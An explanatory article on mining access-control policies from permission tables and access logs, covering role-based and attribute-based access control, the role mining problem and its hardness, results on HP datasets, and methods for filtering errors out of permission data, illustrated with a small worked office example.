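# Mining access-control policies from logs, and what it shows about learning permissions from behavior

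## Permissions, access logs and what policy mining tries to recover

Access control is the branch of computer security concerned with who may do what to which data and devices. An access-control policy sets these permissions in advance, for example by letting payroll clerks but not receptionists open the salary file. Policy mining means computing such a policy from data an organization already has, either its current table of permissions or an access log, which records who performed which operation on which resource, and when. Most of the difficulty in the field comes from using this data, which describes current permissions or past behavior, to determine what the system should allow from now on.

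### One small office, written three ways

In most of this literature, a user is a person with an account. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, defined the word that way and added that it could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots". A resource is anything the system protects, such as a file or a database table. An operation is something a user can do to a resource, and a permission combines an operation with a resource, such as reading the ledger. Cotrini Jimenez (2019), in the ETH Zurich doctoral thesis *Preventing privilege abuse using policy analysis and policy mining*, uses "request" for a pair of one user and one permission, and treats a policy as a function that maps every possible request to yes or no.

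A hypothetical office has two resources, a ledger that belongs to accounts and a client list that belongs to sales. Each resource has a read permission and an edit permission, making four in total. Ana, Ben and Chloe work in accounts, and Dev and Eva work in sales. The owner wants accounts staff to keep the ledger and look up invoice addresses in the client list, and wants sales staff to maintain the client list.

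| | Read ledger | Edit ledger | Read client list | Edit client list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (accounts) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Ben (accounts) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Chloe (accounts) | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Dev (sales) | no | no | yes | yes |
| Eva (sales) | no | no | yes | yes |

The owner's policy allows 13 of the 20 possible requests. A table like this is fine for five people, but it becomes a burden with thousands of users, because every new employee requires a new decision about every permission.

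Role-based access control (RBAC) puts a layer in between. An administrator attaches permissions to roles and then gives roles to users. NIST's *RBAC Library*, a reading list from the US standards institute, names a 1992 paper by David Ferraiolo and Richard Kuhn as the original statement of the idea. The office needs two roles:

- Bookkeeper: read ledger, edit ledger, read client list. Members: Ana, Ben, Chloe.
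- Salesperson: read client list, edit client list. Members: Dev, Eva.

Formally, RBAC consists of two relations, one between users and roles and one between roles and permissions. A user holds a permission if at least one of the user's roles carries it. In the full model of Sandhu and colleagues, a user can also switch roles on and off during a session, so that a powerful role stays inactive until it is needed. Sandhu and colleagues argue that the extra layer is useful because job functions change more slowly than the people who fill them. They cite a NIST study which indicated that a role's permissions change slowly compared with its membership. When a new bookkeeper joins, the administrator makes one assignment instead of four decisions.

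Attribute-based access control (ABAC) does away with the membership lists. Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014), in *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, describe a scheme in which the system checks attributes of the user, the resource and the operation, and sometimes conditions such as the time of day, against written rules. In their example, all nurse practitioners in the cardiology department can view the medical records of heart patients. Two rules cover the office:

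1. A user may read or edit a resource if the user's department is the same as the resource's department.
2. A user whose department is accounts may read the client list.

A request succeeds if it satisfies every condition of at least one rule. Neither rule names a person, so a new colleague needs no new rule, and someone who changes department gets different permissions as soon as their personnel record is updated. The drawback is that an error in a personnel record now produces wrong permissions.

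ABAC is useful where people's needs overlap only partly. Cotrini Jimenez gives the example of a university with 10,000 students and 100 courses, where each student should see the material for the courses they take. Hardly any two students choose the same set, so RBAC could need a role for nearly every student. ABAC needs only one rule, which lets a student see a course if it is on the student's list of courses.

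### The intended policy, the enforced policy and observed use

The table above is the intended policy, which is what the organization wants, whether or not anybody has written it down. The enforced policy is what the system allows, including any mistakes. Suppose the office's administrator updates permissions by hand. When Eva moved from accounts to sales in the spring, the administrator gave her the sales permissions and removed her right to edit the ledger, but forgot to remove her right to read it. Ben arrived in the summer and never received the right to edit the ledger. The enforced policy grants 13 permissions, the same number as the intended policy, but it is wrong in two places.

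Observed use is a third, separate thing. Below is the enforced policy overlaid with a month of the access log. A dash marks a request the system would refuse.

| | Read ledger | Edit ledger | Read client list | Edit client list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | used | used | granted, unused | – |
| Ben | used | – | used | – |
| Chloe | used | used | granted, unused | – |
| Dev | – | – | used | used |
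| Eva | used | – | used | granted, unused |

Xu and Stoller (2018), in *Mining Attribute-Based Access Control Policies from Logs*, represent a log entry as a user, a resource, an operation and a timestamp. Removing timestamps and duplicates leaves a set of user-permission combinations, ten of them in this office. Log completeness, the share of all granted permissions that appear in the log at least once, is 10 out of 13, or 77%. Xu and Stoller also count how often each combination occurs, while Cotrini Jimenez treats a request that occurs a thousand times like one that occurs once. He acknowledges that frequency might be informative, but his datasets did not include it.

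A log entry proves only that the system allowed the act. Eva's reading of the ledger looks exactly like Ana's, though Ana is doing her job and Eva is using a permission she should have lost. Deliberate misuse would leave the same kind of entry. Xu and Stoller say that a log gives only a lower bound on the permissions granted. This is true of the enforced policy but not of the intended policy, which does not allow Eva's access.

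Missing log entries are harder to interpret than recorded ones. Dev never edited the ledger because he is not allowed to, and the owner wants it that way. Ana never opened the client list because she deals only with suppliers and doesn't need it. Chloe did not open the list either, but she will in January, when she posts the annual statements. Ben did not edit the ledger because the system would not let him, and the office's log, like many, records only successful actions. All four cases look the same in the log. A longer log would eventually show that Chloe uses the client list, but it would not help with Ben's case. It would never quite settle Ana's either, because she could still need the list next year, however long she has gone without opening it.

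A miner still has to handle the blanks in some way. A policy that grants only what the log contains would lock Chloe out in January, so a useful policy must include some unlogged grants, meaning permissions it gives even though the log never shows them in use. Some of these grants will be right and others wrong, and it is a separate problem to determine how far one can tell which are which using a positive-only log, meaning one with few or no refusals.

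Least privilege, the principle that a user or program should hold only the permissions its work requires, complicates the target further. By that standard Ana should lose access to the client list, although the owner's policy grants it to her as a member of accounts. Recovering the intended policy and cutting permissions down to what people need are therefore different goals, and a miner that does well at one can do badly at the other. Sandhu and colleagues note that RBAC supports least privilege but cannot enforce it, because a security officer can give a role far more permissions than its members need.

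### Wrong denials and wrong grants

The administrator made two opposite mistakes. Ben's is a wrong denial, because the system withholds a permission that the intended policy gives. Eva's is a wrong grant, or overpermission, because the system gives a permission that the intended policy withholds. The same terms describe errors in a mined policy.

The first time Ben tries to correct a ledger entry, the system refuses. He cannot do his work, so he calls the administrator. Cotrini Jimenez observes that people notice this kind of error quickly because it stops them from working. The administrator cannot tell from one complaint whether Ben is a special case or the rule is wrong, so the usual fix is to add an exception for him by name. As exceptions accumulate, the policy becomes hard to follow, although a cluster of similar ones may eventually reveal what the rule was missing.

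Eva's leftover permission, by contrast, blocks nobody's work, and Eva, the only person placed to notice it, has no reason to complain. She may not even know that she shouldn't read the ledger, though Cotrini Jimenez counts her reading as privilege abuse even then. Any damage comes later, and someone else may do it, since an intruder who takes over her account also gets the leftover permission. Cotrini Jimenez cites Verizon's 2018 data-breach report, which found that 54% of healthcare breaches involved insiders. That figure shows how much insiders matter, but not how many of them held permissions they should not have had, because people can also abuse permissions they properly hold.

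Cotrini Jimenez concludes from this asymmetry that a miner without evidence about a request should risk wrongly denying it. The blocked user will report the error, and few repairs will be needed because requests missing from the log are rare anyway. This seems sound for an office. It is weaker where a rare request is also urgent, because the user has no time to call an administrator. The thesis itself describes such a case, in which a nurse who normally may not open a patient's file needs it because the patient's life is in danger.

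### Why organizations mine policies

Writing a policy by hand is slow, and Xu and Stoller describe developing a first ABAC policy manually as difficult and expensive. They propose mining to automate part of the work, with people still checking the result. Mining is most commonly used for migration. A company that moves from permission lists to roles, or from roles to attributes, has to restate its existing policy in the new form, as does a company that absorbs the permissions of a smaller one it has bought. If a permission table exists, the miner can work from it. Finding a good set of roles that reproduces such a table is called the role mining problem. If there is no table, the rules may be embedded in an old program's code, or no computer may enforce them. A log kept for auditing or accounting may then be the only usable evidence.

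The other motive is to remove unused permissions. A security team mines a policy from the log and looks for permissions that the enforced policy grants but the mined one does not. In the office, this comparison would flag Ana's and Chloe's access to the client list and Eva's right to edit it, although two of these three permissions will be needed later. It would miss the one grant that was actually wrong, because Eva used it.

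### Scoring a mined policy

A deliberately crude miner might give a permission to a whole department if at least half of its staff used it during the month. In accounts, all three people read the ledger and two edited it, so all three get both permissions. Only Ben read the client list, so accounts loses that permission. In sales, both people read the client list, one edited it, and one read the ledger, so Dev and Eva both get all three permissions.

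The mined policy corrects Ben's mistaken denial by letting him edit the ledger. It also extends Eva's mistaken permission to Dev, who never had it, and removes access to the client list for everyone in accounts.

Judged against the intended policy, the mined policy correctly grants 10 of the 20 requests (true positives, TP), wrongly grants 2 (false positives, FP), wrongly denies 3 (false negatives, FN) and correctly denies 5 (true negatives, TN). The standard measures are calculated from these counts.

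| Measure | Formula | In the office |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate: share of intended permissions that the policy grants | TP / (TP + FN) | 10/13 = 0.77 |
| False positive rate: share of forbidden requests that the policy grants | FP / (FP + TN) | 2/7 = 0.29 |
| Precision: share of granted permissions that are intended | TP / (TP + FP) | 10/12 = 0.83 |
| F1: harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 20/25 = 0.80 |
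| Jaccard similarity: overlap of the two sets of permissions divided by their union | TP / (TP + FP + FN) | 10/15 = 0.67 |

A policy can have a low false positive rate even when many of its grants are wrong. Suppose a firm has a million possible requests and intends to allow 10,000 of them. A policy that grants those and 10,000 others has a false positive rate of about 1%, because there are 990,000 forbidden requests, but half of its grants are wrong, so its precision is 50%. F1 and Jaccard similarity avoid this problem by ignoring true negatives. They always rank two policies in the same order, since F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard similarity. Both also weight wrong grants and wrong denials equally, which fits poorly with the asymmetry between Ben and Eva. Cotrini Jimenez notes that an administrator can give critical permissions more weight.

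Computing any of the five numbers requires the intended policy, which is seldom known outside an invented example like this office. Xu and Stoller therefore start from existing policies, generate artificial logs from them, and compare the mined policy with the original, using Jaccard similarity among other measures. With real logs, researchers usually use the log itself in place of the intended policy. Cotrini Jimenez holds back part of the log, computes precision from the held-back entries, and counts as an error any permission the policy grants that appears nowhere in the log.

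With this substitution, the crude miner's true positive rate rises from 0.77 to 0.90, because its policy contains nine of the ten combinations in the office's whole log. Its precision drops to 9/12, or 0.75. Eva's reading of the ledger now counts as a success, and Ben's restored right to edit it counts as a mistake.

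## Role mining from permission tables

Role mining works from a permission table, which records the enforced policy. A blank cell therefore means that the system refuses that request, while a blank in a log has no such definite meaning. The task is hard because a table can be divided into roles in very many ways and may already contain mistakes.

### From interviews to data

The older way to find roles is to ask people. *Breaking the Trade-Off* (Kindynis, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft, describes how specialists from several departments divide the organization's work into small tasks, list the permissions each task needs and build roles from the lists. This "top-down" approach suits a new system with no permissions to examine yet. In a large company it takes a lot of labor, and the roles can become outdated when the business changes. *Minimizing the Number of Roles in Bottom-Up Role-Mining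 using Maximal Biclique Enumeration* (Tripunitara, 2024) traces the concern with identifying roles back to Coyne, a co-author of the 1996 RBAC models, who pointed out that it is the first step in adopting RBAC. Gallagher and colleagues later called it the most expensive step.

Most companies that want roles already have permissions, which reflect years of decisions about who needs what. In 2003 Kuhlmann, Shohat and Schimpf applied clustering and other data-mining techniques to permission records to give role designers a starting point. Vaidya, Atluri and Warner went further in 2006 and generated candidate roles from the permission table alone. Vaidya, Atluri and Guo formally defined the task in 2007, according to Ene, Horne and colleagues (2008) in *Fast Exact and Heuristic Methods for Role Minimization Problems*.

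### The role mining problem

The role mining problem represents the permission table as a matrix of zeros and ones, with a row for each user and a column for each permission. The task is to write this matrix as the product of two smaller ones, a user-role matrix and a role-permission matrix, using as few roles as possible. The product is Boolean, so an entry is still 1 when a user gets the same permission from two roles.

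The office from the previous section can serve as an example. Chloe has the same permissions as Ana, so she can be left out without changing the number of roles needed. The enforced policy for the other four, including the administrator's two mistakes, is this:

| | Read ledger | Edit ledger | Read client list | Edit client list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
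| Dev | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Eva | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

One role per user would reproduce any table, so four roles are certainly enough here. Three also work:

| | Read ledger | Edit ledger | Read client list | Edit client list | Members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Ana |
| Role 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Ben, Eva |
| Role 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Dev, Eva |

Eva gets the right to read the client list from both Role 2 and Role 3. Ordinary matrix multiplication would give a 2 in her cell for that permission, but Boolean multiplication gives a 1.

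Two roles are not enough to reproduce this table, because Ana's right to edit the ledger, Ben's right to read it and Dev's right to edit the client list must each come from a different role. If one role gave Ana her right and Ben his, Ben could also edit the ledger, which the table does not allow. The other two pairs conflict in the same way. Ene and colleagues use this kind of argument on real tables. If no two permissions in a set can share a role, the table needs at least as many roles as the set has permissions.

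A role corresponds to a group of users and a group of permissions, where every user in the first group holds every permission in the second. Graph theorists call this a biclique, and mining the fewest roles means covering all the 1s in the table with the fewest bicliques.

### Why no fast method works on every table

Vaidya, Atluri and Guo showed that the problem is NP-complete by a reduction from the set basis problem, which was already known to be hard. In the set basis problem, one is given a collection of sets and a number k, and must decide whether k basic sets are enough to build every set in the collection by taking unions. If each set in the collection is a user and each element is a permission, then the basic sets are the roles, because a user's permissions are the union of the permissions in the user's roles. Any method that could quickly decide whether k roles suffice would therefore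 solve the set basis problem quickly too. NP-completeness also requires that a proposed solution be easy to check, and one can check a proposed set of k roles by multiplying the matrices.

Almost all computer scientists assume that NP-complete problems have no algorithm that is fast on every input. Tripunitara notes that, under this assumption, no fast algorithm for role mining can guarantee a result even within a factor of n^0.9 of the minimum, where n is the size of the input. The same holds for any other power of n below 1.

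These results concern the worst possible tables, and company tables need not be anything like them.

### What happened on company data

Ene and colleagues, most of them at Hewlett-Packard, tested this on nine datasets. Four came from the rules that gave HP's outside business partners access to its network. Three others were a list of healthcare permissions from the US Veterans Administration, user profiles from a Lotus Domino server and the access records of an HP customer. The last two described which network traffic could pass through firewalls, so the table below omits them.

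| Dataset | Users | Permissions | Assignments | Fewest roles | Roles found by heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas large | 3,485 | 10,127 | 185,294 | 398 | 400 |
| Americas small | 3,477 | 1,587 | 105,205 | 178 | 193 |
| APJ | 2,044 | 1,164 | 6,841 | 453 | 454 |
| EMEA | 35 | 3,046 | 7,220 | 34 | 34 |
| Healthcare | 46 | 46 | 1,486 | 14 | 14 |
| Domino | 79 | 231 | 730 | 20 | 20 |
| Customer | 10,021 | 277 | 45,427 | 276 | 276 |

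The exact method first shrinks the table. In the office, any role that lets Ana edit the ledger can also include her two read permissions, since she is the only member it needs. The algorithm can set those two cells aside and put them back at the end. Repeating this step reduces the office's table to three isolated cells, one for each role. The same process completely solved seven of the nine real datasets and left only 97 and 44 assignments in the other two for a slower search. The largest dataset took about half an hour on an ordinary PC. The heuristic picks a user or permission, builds a role around it, removes what the role covers and repeats, then tidies up roles that contain one another. It took less than a minute on the same dataset.

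The mathematics worked well, but the roles were often of little use. EMEA needs 34 roles for 35 people, and the customer's table needs 276 roles for 277 permissions. Ene and colleagues concede that in such cases role mining only adds a layer of complexity. In Americas large, one role covers 2,804 users, but about four-fifths of the roles each contain a single user and all of that user's permissions. These single-user roles may still be worth checking, since some point to permissions granted by mistake.

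Comparing algorithms more widely is difficult because they are designed for different goals. Tripunitara credits Molloy and colleagues with proposing ways to evaluate such algorithms and generate test data for them, but knows of no published benchmark that came out of that work. In a common kind of test, researchers invent a set of roles, compute the permission table they produce and check whether the miner recovers them. The weakness of this test is that a miner would fail if it found a different, smaller set of roles.

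### How far the methods scale now

A newer public benchmark by Anderer and colleagues is much harder than the HP data. Tripunitara solved only three of its 37 tables with the shrinking step of Ene and colleagues. For the rest, he listed every maximal biclique, meaning one that no further user or permission can join. At least one smallest set of roles always consists only of maximal bicliques, so a standard optimization program can pick the fewest that cover the table. This brought the number of tables solved exactly to 22.

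The number of maximal bicliques predicted how hard a table was to solve far better than the table's size did. One table with 74,347 assignments had fewer than 2,000 maximal bicliques after shrinking, and the program solved it in a second. Another had only 9,371 assignments but more than 45 million maximal bicliques, too many for the program to handle. For harder tables like this one, Tripunitara fixes large bicliques as roles until the remainder is small enough to solve exactly. On the table with 45 million, this method found 30 roles in just under two hours, the same number as in the policy the table apparently came from. The older heuristic had returned 99 roles in less than a second.

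Both approaches perform poorly on the largest tables. The largest benchmark table has 1.33 million assignments, and shrinking it took more than 42 hours on a 64-core server. The older heuristic produced 9,105 roles for it, although 3,000 are known to suffice, and Tripunitara's method did even worse.

Kindynis combines these techniques, switching between them as the remaining problem gets smaller. It starts with a light heuristic on a huge table, then shrinks the problem, chooses greedily among the maximal bicliques, and uses exact optimization once the problem is small. The greedy step needs at most about ln n + 1 times the minimum number of roles, where n is the number of assignments to cover. This guarantee is consistent with the hardness result above because it requires a full list of maximal bicliques, which can grow exponentially with the table.

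Kindynis reports that the framework eliminated more than 99% of assignments in 26 of 31 real systems, which made it possible to find the fewest roles. That fits the HP results better than the benchmark, and suggests that many real tables are easy. A given table may still be hard, since Anderer and colleagues argue that their tables also represent real organizations, but of a different kind. Outside access control, *Compact Representations of Geometric Bipartite Graphs via Weighted Biclique Covers* (2026) used a role-mining heuristic as a baseline on geometric data, where the heuristic often ran out of memory.

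### Small policies and meaningful ones

A policy with the fewest roles is not always the smallest, because someone also has to maintain the links between users and roles and between roles and permissions. With 398 roles, the Americas large dataset needs 87,053 links. When Ene and colleagues minimized roles and links together, they got 928 roles but only 21,987 links, about a quarter as many.

Weighted structural complexity turns this trade-off into a single number:

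w₁ × roles + w₂ × user-role links + w₃ × role-permission links + w₄ × links between roles + w₅ × direct permissions

Roles are linked when one inherits the permissions of another. Direct permissions are exceptions that a user receives outside any role. The organization chooses the weights in the sum. If only roles count and exceptions are forbidden, minimizing the sum is the original role mining problem.

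With every weight set to 1, the three-role policy for the office scores 15: three roles, five user-role links and seven role-permission links. An alternative policy drops Role 1, adds Ana to Role 2 and lets her edit the ledger as a personal exception. It reproduces the same table and scores 12, which is better by this measure, but under it a central part of a bookkeeper's job becomes an exception specific to Ana.

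Role 2 is also odd, because its members in the three-role policy are Ben, who works in accounts, and Eva, who works in sales. They differ from the other employees only in that the administrator made a mistake with each of them. No manager would recognize the role as a job or know whether to give it to a new employee. Ene and colleagues found this to be the biggest obstacle in practice, because their customers were unwilling to deploy roles they could not understand. They concluded that mining can support role design but cannot replace it.

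One remedy is to give the miner personnel data, such as each user's department and job title, so that it can favor roles whose members fit a short description like "everyone in accounts". Such a role has a meaning outside the table, and an administrator can tell who should join it. The miner would be less likely to choose Role 2, because no description by department covers Ben and Eva without also including Ana or Dev. The resulting policy is usually larger, because permissions that fit no description still need their own roles or exceptions. Attributes can also replace roles altogether, as they do in the rule miners discussed later.

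### Exact roles keep every mistake

The basic role mining problem requires the roles to reproduce the table exactly, so every wrong grant and wrong denial in the table reappears in the result, however good the algorithm is. In the office example, Eva can still read the ledger and Ben still cannot edit it. The intended policy needed only two roles, and the third is needed only to reproduce these errors.

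Mining can also spread a mistake to new people. Vaidya, Atluri and colleagues, in *Role Mining in the Presence of Noise*, give an example with four users and five permissions, in which three permissions were granted by mistake and one was wrongly removed. The correct table needs two roles, but the faulty one needs three, one of which combines a legitimate permission with one that nobody should have. Only two people had the mistaken permission before mining, but once it is part of a role, everyone who later joins that role gets it too.

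Vaidya, Atluri and Guo had already defined two variants that relax the requirement. The delta-approximate problem is to find the fewest roles whose table differs from the original in at most δ cells. In the minimal-noise problem, the number of roles is fixed and the goal is to minimize the number of differing cells. Both rely on mistakes being irregular, so that a small set of roles will leave them out.

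In the full office, with Chloe included again, a two-role policy must differ from the enforced table in at least two cells. The intended policy differs in exactly two, because it restores Ben's right to edit the ledger and removes Eva's right to read it. Another two-role policy also differs in only two cells, but it removes Ana's and Chloe's right to edit the ledger and keeps both of the administrator's mistakes. Neither variant ranks the first policy above the second.

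The algorithm that Vaidya and colleagues tested would choose the second. It repeatedly adds the role that covers the most uncovered permissions, and stops once at most δ are left. With δ set to 2, it first gives Ana, Ben, Chloe and Eva a role for reading the ledger and the client list, then gives Dev and Eva a role for reading and editing the client list. It then stops, leaving only Ana's and Chloe's permissions to edit the ledger uncovered. The algorithm can leave out permissions but never add them, so it could not have given Ben any he lacked. Vaidya and colleagues accept this limitation because they consider surplus permissions a greater security risk than missing ones, and probably a more common error. An example with only five people is a harsh test, though. On real permission data, they found that the algorithm tended to keep correct permissions and leave out doubtful ones.

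## Removing errors from permission data before mining roles

An exact role miner builds every mistake in a permission table into its roles, and an approximate one may leave out correct entries. In *Automatic Migration to Role-Based Access Control* (Molloy, 2010), one program looks for entries that don't fit the rest of the table, and an administrator approves or rejects its suggested changes. A second program then mines roles from the corrected table.

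Even a few errors can greatly increase the number of roles found if they aren't removed first. On one artificial table, the heuristic of Ene and colleagues found 40 roles. After Molloy added 4% noise, it found 595. Cleaning the noisy table first reduced the number to 84.

### Cleaning by matrix decomposition

The cleaning method that did best overall in Molloy's tests was singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard technique from linear algebra. It writes the permission table X as a sum of patterns:

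X = s₁a₁b₁ᵀ + s₂a₂b₂ᵀ + s₃a₃b₃ᵀ + …

In each pattern, a gives every user a weight, b gives every permission a weight, and the number s measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. The patterns are ordered from strongest to weakest. Adding them all up reproduces the table exactly, including its mistakes, while adding up only the first k gives an approximation that keeps the strong regularities and loses the weak ones.

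The cells of this approximation contain decimals, so Molloy turns every value above 0.5 into a grant and everything else into a blank. He then compares the result with the original table, treating grants that disappeared as suspected wrong grants and new ones as suspected wrong denials. The patterns can't serve as roles because their weights may be fractional or negative.

Suppose 20 clerks all hold the same five permissions, and one can also approve payments, a right left over from an earlier job. With k = 1, that clerk's cell for approving payments comes out at about 0.05, so the filter removes the grant. The filter can also suggest adding a permission. If one clerk lacked one of the five shared permissions, that cell would come out at about 0.78, and the filter would suggest granting it.

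Choosing k is hard. If it is too high, the approximation reproduces the errors, and if it is too low, small but real roles disappear. An administrator who can estimate the number of errors can pick the smallest k for which the approximation changes no more cells than that number. Alternatively, the administrator can keep adding patterns until another one barely changes the table.

Molloy also suggests a stricter cutoff than 0.5 for sensitive permissions. If nobody has rated their sensitivity, he proposes using rarity instead, assuming that organizations give sensitive permissions to few people. This makes a rare permission even more likely to be removed, whether or not its holder needs it.

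### How many errors the filter removed

Molloy tested the method on four artificial tables, where he knew which entries were correct. He added errors to 5–15% of the permissions, with about five wrong grants for every wrong denial, because wrong denials tend to get reported and fixed. Some users and permissions received more errors than others. In the main test, he gave every method the number of errors. In a further test with SVD, he added similar errors but withheld their number, and kept every pattern above a fixed strength.

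| Table | Errors added (wrong grants / wrong denials) | Errors left, number known | Errors left, number unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | 197 / 39 | 29 / 26 | 37 / 216 |
| Two-level roles | 740 / 148 | 3 / 6 | 258 / 479 |
| Random roles | 573 / 114 | 10 / 2 | 73 / 1,654 |
| Role tree | 198 / 38 | 16 / 11 | 0 / 3,350 |

When the number of errors was known, the filter cut the total by between 77% and 99%, counting any new errors it introduced. Without that number, it still removed most of the wrong grants but also removed many rightful permissions. On the role tree it withdrew about four-fifths of all permissions, because many of the roles there were small and produced only weak patterns. A company cleaning its own table would have to run the filter without that number, since it doesn't know how many mistakes it has made.

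Molloy also ran an algorithm for the δ-approximate role mining problem, with δ set to the true number of errors. On all four tables, the output had about twice as many errors as he had added, so nearly all of the algorithm's changes must have been to correct entries. Vaidya and colleagues had found approximate role mining more selective on real permission data.

The real tables had no list of errors to check against, so Molloy hid 20% of the cells in three of them and used the decomposition methods to predict what the hidden cells contained. A randomly chosen hidden grant received a higher score than a randomly chosen hidden blank at least 95% of the time. This shows that real permissions follow strong patterns, but it shows little about errors, because a prediction counted as correct if it matched the hidden cell, even when the grant in that cell was a mistake.

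### Permissions explained by roles or by chance

In *Role Mining with Probabilistic Models*, Frank, Buhmann and Basin (2012) object to treating role mining as compression. They assume that hidden roles produced most of the table and that some unknown process produced the exceptions, and they look for the most probable roles given the data. They do not need to know the number of roles or exceptions in advance.

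In their main model, each role has a probability β of lacking a given permission. A user goes without the permission only if all of the user's roles lack it:

P(blank from roles) = β₁ × β₂ × … over the user's roles

A second process ignores roles and grants the permission with probability r, like a biased coin. Each cell in the table comes from this noise process with probability ε and from the roles otherwise:

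P(cell) = ε · P(cell from noise) + (1 − ε) · P(cell from roles)

The program adjusts the roles, their members, ε and r to make the observed table as probable as it can. It can then estimate the probability that a particular grant came from noise.

For the clerk who can approve payments, suppose ε is 0.05, r is 0.5, and the clerks' role carries this permission with probability 0.01. Noise produces this grant with probability 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, and the role produces it with probability 0.95 × 0.01 = 0.0095. The grant is therefore about 72% likely to be noise.

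Frank and colleagues mined roles from 80% of a table's users and tested them on the other 20%. They gave each new user the roles of the most similar user in the first group, then measured the error as the share of cells where the resulting permissions differed from the new user's real ones. Memorizing one person's odd permissions doesn't help on this test, because other people are unlikely to have the same ones.

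They compared two of their own models with several other methods, mostly on the HP data. Multi-assignment clustering (MAC) is the model described above. The disjoint decomposition model (DDM) gives each user exactly one role. The greedy method picks roles one at a time to reduce the mismatch with the table. As a baseline, the last column below gives the error of a policy that grants nothing. This error equals the share of cells that contain a grant.

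| Dataset | MAC | DDM | Greedy method | Granting nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | 2.4% | 1.9% | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| Americas small | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Firewall 1 | 4.6% | 4.5% | 13.6% | 12% |
| Firewall 2 | 3.4% | 11.3% | 19.5% | 19% |
| Domino | 1.7% | 1.7% | 2.3% | 4.0% |
| EMEA | 8.7% | 8.4% | 7.3% | 6.8% |

MAC was the most reliable method, and it also did best on a large company's table with 4,900 users. Frank and colleagues conclude that their models generalize well on many kinds of data, while the success of other methods depends on the dataset. The firewall results support this conclusion, but the customer data does not, because every method did worse there than a policy that grants nothing. The customer table needs almost as many roles as it has permissions, so it may have little role structure to find. The EMEA results are weaker evidence because that table has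 only 35 users.

The models also performed well with artificial noise. With up to 75% of cells randomized, error rates in the reconstructed tables peaked at 8% for wrong denials and 7.5% for wrong grants. The model's confidence in a cell was a good predictor of whether it was correct. However, the test used the kind of noise that the model assumes.

Molloy tried both models on his noisy tables and got much worse results. On the table with random roles, MAC left 818 errors, more than the 687 he had added, while SVD left about 12. MAC also took 5,715 seconds, compared with 0.02 seconds for SVD. Molloy had to limit MAC to two roles per user to get it to run, which may have worsened its results. He suggests that the probabilistic models are better at finding the permissions that belong in roles than at finding errors.

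### Roles from usage logs

A usage log records how often people use each permission, which a permission table does not. Xu and Stoller credit the idea of mining policies from logs to Molloy, Park and Chari, who developed algorithms in 2012 for mining roles from logs. Chari, Molloy and Park's IBM patent on the same approach, *Role mining with user attribution using generative models* (2015), applies topic models to permission tables and logs.

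Researchers first developed topic models to sort text. The best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation, treats a document as a mixture of topics and a topic as a set of words with different probabilities. To mine roles, one puts a user in place of the document and the user's logged actions in place of the words. The topics then become roles:

P(action | user) = sum over roles of P(action | role) × P(role | user)

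If 90% of a user's logged actions are bookkeeping and the rest are sales work, the model might describe the user as 90% bookkeeper and 10% salesperson. The patent also uses the author-topic model, designed to link topics to a text's authors. In access control, attributes such as job title can replace the authors, so that the model links roles to kinds of employees.

An administrator cannot assign part of a role, so they need a cutoff to turn these shares into memberships. A low cutoff gives people roles because of a few stray actions, while a high one can remove a role that somebody needs only in January. Unused leftover permissions drop out, which is an advantage over working from a table. But Eva, the salesperson in the office example who still reads the ledger, makes her mistaken permission look more justified each time she uses it.

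### Dropping rules that explain too little

Xu and Stoller (2013), in *Mining Attribute-based Access Control Policies*, look for errors during mining instead of beforehand. Their algorithm builds rules from the attributes of users and resources and gives each rule a quality score. An extension for noisy data drops rules that score below a threshold and reports as suspect every permission that only those rules cover.

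In the office, Eva can read the ledger but Dev, her only colleague in sales, cannot, so her permission needs a rule that names her. That rule covers a single permission, which makes it an obvious candidate for removal. A rule that lets accounts staff read the ledger covers three people without naming any of them. Xu and Stoller tested the algorithm against known policies, as they did for logs, and in some experiments they added errors to the permissions and attributes.

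In their later version for logs, Xu and Stoller allow the mined policy to leave out some permissions that people have used, because the log may record uses that should not have been possible. The penalty for leaving one out is proportional to its relative frequency, which is its share of all log entries, so doubling the length of the log doesn't change the penalty if people behave the same way. They also consider frequency when detecting noise. If Eva opens the ledger once by accident, a filter of this kind will tend to discard the permission, but the penalty for leaving it out is higher if she reads the ledger every day.

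### When many people share the same error

All of these filters work best if errors are rare and scattered. Frank and colleagues assume this explicitly in their model, where a separate coin toss decides each noisy cell. Molloy's test noise was less even, but he did not add errors shared by a whole group.

Suppose 15 of the 20 clerks can approve payments, but no clerk should be able to. Perhaps an administrator set up one account incorrectly and copied it for every new clerk. With k = 1, SVD gives the 15 holders a value of about 0.80 for this permission and the other five about 0.69. All 20 values are above the cutoff, so the filter keeps the 15 wrong grants and suggests adding five more. In this example, the filter works much like a majority vote, removing the permission if up to nine clerks hold it and giving it to everyone if at least eleven do.

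Adding a second pattern stops the error from spreading but does not remove it. With k = 2, the approximation reproduces the table exactly, so all 15 clerks keep the permission. The rule Molloy used when the number of errors was unknown would choose k = 2, because 15 shared grants form a pattern strong enough to pass its limit. A single clerk's leftover permission forms a pattern just below the limit, so the filter discards it.

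Frank and colleagues' model gives a similar result. If the clerks' role now carries the permission with a probability of 75%, and the other numbers stay the same, the chance that any one of the 15 grants is noise falls from 72% to about 3%. Independent errors would give these particular 15 clerks the same mistaken permission less than once in a trillion trillion tries. The calculation is correct for independent errors, but copying an account with a mistaken permission 14 times repeats a single error.

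The held-out test would not expose the mistake either. A new clerk's most similar colleague probably has the permission too, so a role that contains it predicts the new clerk's permissions well. Molloy says that the table alone cannot reveal errors that form a strong pattern, such as an incorrectly assigned role.

Such errors may be common. Molloy names job changes as a frequent source of wrong grants. Someone who moves from accounts to sales may keep a whole set of accounts permissions, and if several people make the same move, their combined permissions can look like a role. Hospital logs show that deliberate misuse can also spread through a group.

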